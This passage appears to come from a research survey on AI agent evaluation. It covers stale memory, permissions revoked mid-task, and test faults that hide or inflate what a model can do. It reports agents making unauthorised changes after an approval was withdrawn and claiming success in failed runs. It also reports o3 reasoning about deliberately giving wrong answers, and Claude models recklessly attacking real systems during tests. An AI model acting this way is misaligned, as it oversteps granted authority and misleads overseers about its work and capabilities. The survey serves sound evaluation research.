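|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | "Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance" | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | "Suggest a commute plan for this week" | 71% | 55% |

A model can therefore recognise that a memory no longer applies and still act on it when a user's request assumes it is still true. Some of the expected inferences are debatable, though. In one case, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user might be travelling, so a low score may partly reflect reasonable caution.

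### Old tool results and old habits

After an agent reads a file, the old contents stay in its context even if someone edits the file. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave agents 40 question-answering tasks and changed the files immediately after an agent read them. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files did not change. The agents could have read the files again, but had no signal that they should.

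An agent could use elapsed time to decide when to recheck facts that change, such as stock prices. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again.

An agent's memory of how to use a tool can also become out of date when the tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then changed the tool before giving them a similar task. In one test, the researchers renamed the calendar's "attendees" field "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name but saved the meeting without any participants.

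When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% and told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Many copied their earlier call even though they had the new field name in front of them.

A pre-release test that starts every task with an empty memory would miss this problem. A test that includes a history of earlier work can also miss it if the tester wrote that history. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent checked the saved result, the agents copied that habit and succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% after doing the earlier task themselves.

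### Access revoked before the query runs

Security engineers call the delay between checking a condition and relying on it a "time-of-check to time-of-use" gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work and found a possible gap in 56. In the tasks that used the messaging service Slack, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. These figures measure opportunities for error, not how often errors occurred. Agents that use a web browser face the same problem because a page can change while the model is deciding where to click (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

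Consider an agent that is preparing a salary report for an analyst:

1. At 10:00:00, the agent asks the access service whether the analyst may read the payroll table. The answer is yes.
2. At 10:00:20, a manager revokes the analyst's access.
3. At 10:00:30, the agent runs the query through a connection that is still open, and the database returns the salaries.

The agent checked the permission, and every tool worked. A test for changes to the payroll table would also have passed, because only the permission changed. A second permission check would have caught the problem at 10:00:25 but not at 10:00:15. Restoring the restriction afterwards doesn't help, because revoking access cannot recall information that someone has already received (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

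For accidental changes, the risk depends mostly on the length of the gap. If managers revoke an approval at an average rate λ, the chance that they do so during a short gap g is about

λ × g.

If approvals are revoked once per 1,000 hours, the chance of a revocation in a 30-second gap between approval and action is about 1 in 120,000. For a two-hour gap, it is about 1 in 500. Agents that work for hours on an early approval are therefore much more exposed than those in short tests. An attacker could also time the revocation to fall within even a short gap.

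Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when such a change happens. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

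| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so it was hardly to blame. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change with an ordinary read, but Sol still made 8 unauthorised changes and Sonnet made 9. Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's filters blocked some requests.

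A status tool helped only the models that used it. Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. The results with notices are consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on explicit permission changes. That record is therefore little evidence about how it handles changes made without notice.

Santos-Grueiro also added revocable permissions to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and withdrew them just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. The scorer compares only the final database with the expected one, so it cannot detect a missing permission.

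Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found five security advisories describing faults, all since fixed, in which an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In one, after a user of OpenClaw approved a script, the agent could run a rewritten version under the same approval.

### Wrong answers and unsafe actions

Most of this research measures wrong answers, not safety. StaleBench, STALE and the experiments by Liu and colleagues grade answers to questions, and the Memory Trust Gap tasks are mostly harmless bookings. The work by Xu and colleagues is also relevant to honesty, because the agents reported success after failing. Outdated packages are a security risk, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen versions were vulnerable.

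Only Santos-Grueiro directly measured whether agents broke a rule about what they were allowed to do. None of these experiments tested whether outdated information makes an agent accept a harmful request. This could plausibly happen if, for example, an old note still describes a user as a licensed pharmacist, but a high error rate on questions about cycling teams is weak evidence of how often it would.

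### Dates, retirement and rechecking

Dates and warnings rely on the model to detect that information has changed, while other remedies remove the old information or block actions based on it.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show the year of each note (Murshed) | Qwen2.5-14B with the newer note first: 32.9% to 95.7% correct | Needs reliable dates |
| Warn that a file has changed (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5: 50% to 65% correct | 3% more tokens |
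| Make the agent read what changed (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5: 50% to 90% correct | 83% more tokens |
| Update the old result in the context (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5: 50% to 100% correct | 15% fewer tokens, but detects only edits made through one tool |
| Check the saved result after acting (Xu and colleagues) | Six models: 46% to 91% success | 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 when experience is current |
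| Look up the latest package version before saving (Sharma and colleagues) | Corrected 93% of Claude Opus 5.5's outdated choices | Can override a deliberate choice of an older version |
| Retire outdated memories (Chao and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini: 8.7% to 68.0% correct | A model must review related memories when new information arrives |

Warnings have to be specific to help much. When Xu and colleagues told agents only that the service had been updated and pointed them to its documentation, the success rate rose from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised it to 99%, but this barely helped when the documentation omitted the detail that had changed.

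Retiring old facts works well if the software can identify notes about the same fact. One method in StaleBench overwrote the old note whenever a new one contained the same full name, and 97.2% of its top results were current. When later notes used short forms such as a surname, the share fell to 16.9%. Retiring facts can also delete ones that are still true. When a small model made the decisions, one system in Murshed's tests lost every version of 13% of the facts.

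The software that reads the memory also has to check which facts are marked as outdated. Graphiti, a memory system that agents already use, marked most of the outdated facts correctly, but its default search didn't use the marks. Its top result was current for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, that rose to 83.3%.

Rechecking permissions shortly before acting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Lilienthal and Hong joined pairs of tools so that the second ran immediately after the first, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate recheck caught every approval that had already been withdrawn, but failed in all 15 runs where the withdrawal came just after it.

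To close the gap completely, the service must check the permission and make the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Santos-Grueiro built a gate called CommitGate to do this. It resembles ARGUS and prevented every unauthorised change in the tests. The whole process took about 50 milliseconds, on average less than 1 millisecond longer than with a simpler authorisation check.

The larger problem is work that the service refuses. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because each approval applied only to the version of the record that existed before that change. Agents also differ in how well they recover from a refusal. When a permitted way forward existed, Sol found it in 30 of 42 runs and Sonnet in 16 of 42. Clear instructions can make recovery easier. In a set of coding tasks, the release instructions named a separately approved test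 site as a fallback. When permission to publish to the live site was withdrawn without notice, Sol, Fable and Sonnet used the fallback in 11 of 12 runs.

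## Can faults in the evaluation itself hide what a model can do?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which fault to cause and when. Test setups also fail by accident, such as when a computer runs out of memory, a grader rejects a correct answer, or a time limit ends a run that was about to succeed. The agent then scores zero on a task it could have done. If the task was to break into a network, that score makes the model seem less dangerous than it is.

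### Errors in both directions

| Fault in the test | Measured capability |
|---|---|
| A tool is missing or crashes | Too low |
| A time or token limit ends the run early | Too low |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Too low |
| The grader counts a refusal as inability | Too low |
| The agent can find the answer online or in the test files | Too high |
| The grader accepts incomplete answers | Too high |
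| The agent starts with more access than intended | Too high |

A test that understates a dangerous capability gives false reassurance, and the developer may leave out safeguards that the model needs. Overstating the capability may lead the developer to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, but it doesn't give false reassurance. For useful capabilities, the false reassurance comes from scores that are too high, as when a company buys a coding agent because of an inflated score.

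Both kinds of error can occur in one test and cancel out. Let c be the share of tasks the model can really do, u the share of those that it fails because of a fault, and v the share of the other tasks that it passes because of a leak or a weak grader. The measured score is

s = c(1 − u) + (1 − c)v.

Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks (c), and the test wrongly fails 10% of those (u) and wrongly passes 15% of the rest (v). The score is then 54% + 6% = 60%, which is exactly right even though the test gave the wrong result on 12% of the tasks. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the setup worked, and the tasks that the model wrongly failed could include the most dangerous ones.

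One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, whatever goes wrong in other runs, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do it that time, with those tools and that budget. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks a harmful capability, so it depends on failures as evidence.

### Memory limits and crashes

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much a score can depend on hardware alone. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of crashes mostly unrelated to the model.

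The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's software shut down any task that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's software allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six different allowances. The table shows three of them.

| Allowance | Runs that crashed | Success compared with the strict limit |
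|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Avoided crashes explain only part of the 6-point gap. Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but had little effect on success, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether lowered the crash rate by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that rise.

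The rest came from approaches that need a powerful computer. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up the memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the calculations from scratch and need much less memory. A strict memory limit therefore favours models that use less, and a tester who fixed every crash would still underestimate the others. For a dangerous capability, a generous limit is usually more relevant, because someone who wants to misuse a model can rent a bigger computer.

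The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, where tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models unless the testers used matching setups. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

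Some of the tasks also needed repair. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released in May 2026. Eight had allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution, and nine relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built. Most of the retested agents scored higher on the new version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, and no task remained unsolved. Before the repairs, a reader could have wrongly concluded that those tasks were too hard for current agents.

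### Budgets that end a run early

A long task can use tens of millions of tokens, and testers usually set a limit to control costs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding by Folkerts and colleagues that scores on simulated cyberattacks rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. In other words, for T tokens,

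score = a + b × log₁₀ T,

where a and b are constants, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of points. If b were 15, a test that stopped at 5 million tokens would give a score 15 points lower than one that stopped at 50 million. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that most evaluations understate what an agent could do without such a limit.

A limit on time or tokens can hide what a model can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of its 12 runs before they succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’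 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a five-hour limit would have stopped all of them. The model might have worked faster if it had known about a deadline, but a tester with a five-hour limit could easily have reported a success rate of zero.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. The institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

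Limits also affect some models more than others. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set hardware allowances and gave agents eight hours per task, a limit that leading models rarely reach. Most remaining errors were refusals or outputs that exceeded a token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and often had trouble staying within its output limit. The team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet's score may partly reflect that choice.

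A tester can check for this problem by plotting success against the budget. If the curve is still rising where the budget ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Tool errors in run logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail mark alone can't reveal such problems and that evaluators should read the logs, which record everything the agent received and did. They report that in many evaluations, tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks. One of their sources, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks.

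This doesn't mean that more than half of the failures were spurious. An agent that calls a working tool incorrectly has made its own mistake. But some failures clearly came from the test:

- Adding missing software packages to a cybersecurity test raised performance by 10%.
- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, a grader that was too strict about numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
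- UK AI Security Institute researchers found that they had underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because some models refused the task or stopped engaging with it.

Scaffolds can also make a model look weaker than it is, and Kapoor and colleagues found that they sometimes fail silently. When OpenAI removed one option from its programming interface, several scaffolds stopped working with two of its models. A benchmark's instructions can also hide what a model can do. One benchmark tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the information it needed.

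A model may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considered giving wrong answers because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Repairing the tools would not correct a score lowered in this way.

Evaluators can also use logs to find passes that look normal but inflate the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contained leaked data, and they discarded its results. In other tests, agents searched for the benchmark online and copied the answers.

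In tests for dangerous capabilities, the failed runs are the most important to read closely. An agent might complete the hardest part of an attack and then run out of time on a routine step. Pass/fail scoring would count that run as a failure, but evaluators could see from the log that the agent already had most of the capability.

### Tasks that are wrong

Sometimes every tool works but the task itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that asks agents to add features to existing software. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark with similar problems, but withdrew that recommendation after this audit.

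An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

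Some faults lower scores and others raise them. A capable agent fails when tests require details that the instructions never mention, or when the instructions point it towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers judged this last fault to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. If the engineers are right, the AI-assisted review missed more than half of the tasks that are too easy to pass.

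Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks. Models may have passed these by luckily guessing unstated requirements, by submitting incomplete solutions, or because they saw the original code in training.

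OpenAI uses capability results in its decisions about releases and safety. It warns that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A developer could cite a low score on such a benchmark as evidence of safety when the score is low because the grader is too strict.

### Two setup errors in 2026

The Zero Energy test also had a setup error, which, according to Thesis9, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models still had no login details, but the institute treated the result as if the attacker had already gained a foothold in the network.

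The mistake makes the models look better at breaking in from outside, so the runs are weak evidence of that ability, but they remain strong evidence of what the models can do from a foothold. The test was also easier than a real attack because no security staff were responding and one standard protection was off, as it didn't work well in the simulation. The institute nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. The next version of the network will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

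GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even with the same head start and its safeguards off. This extra access makes the result better evidence of a real limit than a failure under the intended conditions would have been, although the doubt about its budget remains.

An infrastructure fault also ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. The institute reported success in all 11 completed runs, and counting the interrupted run as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%. If the other 11 runs had all failed, however, the interrupted run would have mattered, because a single success would have shown that the model had the capability.

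*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a different kind of setup error. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular, which builds simulated networks for testing models, had the same problem with some of its networks that summer.

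Internet access can inflate a capability score, because an agent may find answers or tools that the testers meant to exclude. The false instruction also makes the models' behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that believes a target is simulated hasn't knowingly chosen to attack a real company. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it did find that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned.

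An evaluator could reasonably exclude these runs from a capability score because the setup was wrong, but discarding them altogether would lose evidence about how the models respond when a supposed simulation shows signs of being real. In the UK institute's earlier test of Astra, by contrast, the internet was simulated, and the model may have suspected it.

### Separating genuine failures from spurious ones

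Whether a failure is genuine depends on the evaluator's claim. Suppose an agent fails a cybersecurity task because a software package is missing. The failure is genuine if the claim is that this exact product, with these tools, cannot do the task, but spurious if the claim is that the model lacks the ability, because a determined user could install the package. Kirgis and colleagues make the same distinction for token limits.

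A tester can change the suspected cause of a failure and run the task again, as Anthropic did with memory. If the agent succeeds, the earlier failure didn't show that it lacked the ability. If it still fails, the suspected fault probably didn't matter. The tester can also run a known correct solution in the same environment. If that solution fails, the environment or the grader is wrong.

Other cases require judgment. Kirgis and colleagues worked through the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, starting with those that almost no agent could solve and those where stronger models did relatively worse. They then gave two AI judges a procedure for each failed run:

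1. Confirm that the benchmark marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent broke the written policy. If it did, the failure is genuine.
3. Check whether the agent ignored what the user asked for. If it did, the failure is genuine.
4. Look for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passed the earlier checks and such a fault best explains the failure.

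The researchers checked all 50 tasks by hand and concluded that 25 were faulty. Without those tasks, the share that an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The AI judges flagged too many tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35, but the researchers considered 12 of those sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 they considered sound. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have wrongly excused agents' failures on 12 tasks. Researchers at Amazon had separately reviewed the same benchmark and agreed with the manual check on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful reviewers disagreed on nearly one task in five.

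### Excusing only some of the errors

The τ-bench procedure examines only failures, so it can raise a score but never lower it. When the researchers removed 25 of the 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which is equivalent to 10.4 solved tasks before the removal and 10 after. The removed tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 solved tasks, a success rate of 1.6%. A rate this low would be expected if the tasks were impossible, but also if they were sound and simply the hardest in the set. The manual check and the agreement with Amazon's review make it more likely that the tasks were impossible.

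Correcting only one kind of error can also make an accurate score wrong. In the earlier example, the model could do 60% of the tasks and scored 60%. Correcting only the unfair failures raises the score to 66%, while correcting only the undeserved passes lowers it to 54%.

Which evaluation faults a developer is tempted to correct depends on what the developer hopes to show. On a coding benchmark, a developer has reason to look for unfair failures and leave lucky passes alone. When the test is for a dangerous capability, the developer may prefer to explain away successes, for example by citing the extra access in Zero Energy, while accepting every failure as proof of inability. This second habit is more dangerous because it can hide risk. An evaluator who corrects only unfair failures on a dangerous task will tend to overestimate the risk, which is defensible if the report presents the result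 as an upper estimate.

Reviewers should apply the same checks to passes and failures to get a fair estimate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for errors in both, and its engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers likewise removed two tasks because models refused them and two because their solutions were public. They also require every model to be rerun when they change the agent's environment, and every run to be regraded when they change only the grader. A developer who follows these rules can't rerun or regrade only the runs with unwelcome results.

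Missing runs also make a score uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solved 70% of those 477. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the missing 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. For a dangerous capability, the developer should report the upper figure as well, because the hardest tasks to run may also matter most.

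## What makes a degraded-input test good evidence?

Deliberate faults can mislead as much as accidental ones, for example if they are too few, too unlike real faults, or too familiar to the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions a safety test must meet before its result supports a claim about deployment. Kaur wrote them for tests of harmful requests, but they also apply to fault injection.

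| Condition | What it requires | How a fault-injection test can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Enough runs | The test can tell a real difference from chance | It runs twelve tasks once with a fault and once without |
| Representative inputs | Test inputs resemble those in deployment | It injects only timeouts, but the real tools mostly return partial results |
| Generalisation | Passing reflects a general ability, not familiarity with the test items | The developer trained the model on the same broken search tool |

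More runs can't make up for unrepresentative inputs. Kaur shows that a test with no failures doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the test to deployment. For example, an agent could handle 10,000 timeouts correctly and still mishandle every partial result.

### Comparing faulted runs with clean ones

Agents vary so much from run to run that a fault can look harmful when it had no effect. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a separate clean run by the same model on the same task. Two clean runs can also end in different states, so the table includes the result for pairs of clean runs as a baseline.

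| Fault | Runs that matched a clean run |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, but without the first row, a reader might conclude that timeouts spoiled 40% of runs. The recovery rate for clean runs also ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% across models, so each model needs its own clean runs.

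Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) ten times each on all 500 tasks. The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". Only the second run fixed the bug. A small change in wording can therefore alter a result as much as a fault can, and telling the two apart requires averaging over many runs. Neither scaffold used compaction, so the study does not show how much variation summaries add.

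The clean and faulted runs should use the same tasks, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares each run that contains an injected error with a clean run of the same task. With only one pair per task, much of the difference between runs could still be due to chance. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies corrupted model weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each of 218 tasks.

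Some tests, such as *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), inject faults only into tasks that the agent has already solved once, to avoid blaming the fault for failures on tasks that were always too hard. But an agent that solves a task half the time will pass this filter half the time, and will then fail half of its later runs even without a fault. This problem matters little in *SSCBench*, which measures whether agents rely on false information. A test of task completion would need new runs without faults after the filter, for comparison.

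Random faults create a different problem because they are more likely to appear in runs with more tool calls. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. An agent that makes 3 calls has a 39% chance of meeting at least one fault, and an agent that makes 15 calls has a 91% chance. Struggling agents tend to make more calls, so runs that contain a fault will look worse even if the faults have no effect. A fair comparison is between all runs with faults switched on, whether or not a fault occurred, and all runs with faults switched off.

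Testers must also decide how to count runs in which the agent never encountered the fault. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing-tool fault took effect in 71% of runs and the renamed parameter in 74%. Kraishan excluded the other runs, whereas *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* kept 118 such runs in its results. Excluding them leaves only the runs in which the agent's own choices led it to the fault, so testers should report the rate both with and without the exclusion.

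Runs that reach a step limit also need a separate count. Kraishan's agents ran out of steps in 23.2% of clean runs and 31.7% of runs with a renamed parameter. An agent that runs out of steps may never reach the point where it would have broken a rule, so a fault that wastes steps can make the agent look more obedient.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent uploads files without a scan in 2% of clean runs and 5% of runs with an unreliable scanner. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a clean rate p₀ and a faulted rate p_c, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

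n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / (p_c − p₀)².

Here that gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585 runs per condition and 1,170 in total. Detecting a small difference takes far more runs than detecting a large one.

| Clean rate | Faulted rate | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |

Kraishan ran each model 48 times per condition with the standard prompt. Pooled over six models, those runs were enough to show the large gap between noticing error messages and noticing wrong values, but 48 runs would be far too few to distinguish a 2% rate from a 5% rate for a single model.

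Showing that a result carries over to degraded inputs requires a separate sample-size calculation. If the true rate is 2% in both conditions and the margin is two percentage points, a standard equivalence test with 80% power needs about 840 runs per condition.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur gives the usual correction. With m runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of

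1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For ten runs per task and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the number of runs from 585 to about 1,110. This correction is too large for a paired comparison, because a task that is hard in both conditions affects both rates, and its effect partly cancels out. The full correction applies when the tester reports a single rate, such as the share of faulted runs with a violation.

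A test also needs more runs when some faults don't take effect. If the fault occurs in only 70% of runs, the overall rate in the faulted condition falls from 5% to 4.1%, and the tester needs about 1,050 runs per condition.

The report should also specify what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of the responses were harmful. A tester who runs 30 fault scenarios 20 times each should report both how many of the 600 runs failed and how many of the 30 scenarios had at least one failure.

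### Did the agent see the contradiction?

When an agent repeats a false tool result, it may have ignored contradictory evidence or never received any. SSCBench separates these cases. He et al. injected four kinds of false information into τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and recorded when each agent first received contradictory evidence. They tested five models in 1,191 faulted runs.

In one kind of fault, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by opening the reservation again. He et al. counted a run as "adopted" if the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Agents did so in 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis.

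| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report 72% of the time overall. Those that had not yet seen the contradiction relied on it every time, and those that had seen it did so 30% of the time. The 72% is a fair measure of how often this fault leads to a false claim, but only the 17 runs in the first row show agents relying on the report despite evidence against it.

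The models differed mainly in whether they reopened the reservation to check the report. GPT-5.6 Luna reopened it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reopened it in 30 runs and relied on the report in all of them. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek doesn't check, but no evidence of what it would do if it saw that the reservation contradicted the report. A developer might fix the failure to check by making the scaffold reread every changed record, but that would not help an agent that ignores what it reads.

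The order of events can also depend on small details of the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, runs with a timely contradiction fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and runs in which agents relied on the report rose from 76 to all 115. The same model sometimes checked in one run of a case and not in another.

Other faults in SSCBench put the contradiction in the same tool result as the error. One moved a return flight to an earlier date, which conflicted with the outbound date next to it. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. This is much clearer evidence that agents failed to notice the error, because they didn't need to make another call to find the contradiction.

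### Behaviour labels and known answers

Testers often have a person or a model read each run and label what the agent did. To check the labels, they can have two graders label the same runs and calculate kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance. If the graders agree on a share a of runs and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Two graders in Kraishan's study agreed on 85.9% of runs. Chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, so κ was 0.69, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

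| Study | What the graders judged | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Adeniji and colleagues | Whether the agent verified the tool's result | 0.29 |
| Kraishan | Whether it ignored, acknowledged or explained away a problem | 0.47 |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Which type of behaviour it showed, such as a retry loop | 0.58 |
| Kraishan | Whether it treated the result as a problem at all | 0.69 |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Whether its answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure | 0.91 |

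The last result came from grading against known correct answers. The two judges agreed on 94% of runs, compared with 67% when they had to name the type of behaviour. But both judges were Claude models, and related models can make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

Checking an agent's final answer against a known one doesn't show how the agent reached it. In a run that Adeniji and colleagues describe, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. A grader who checks only the final answer would count this as a success, while an automatic check for repeated tool calls would record that the agent verified nothing. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model replaced the calculator's result without saying so.

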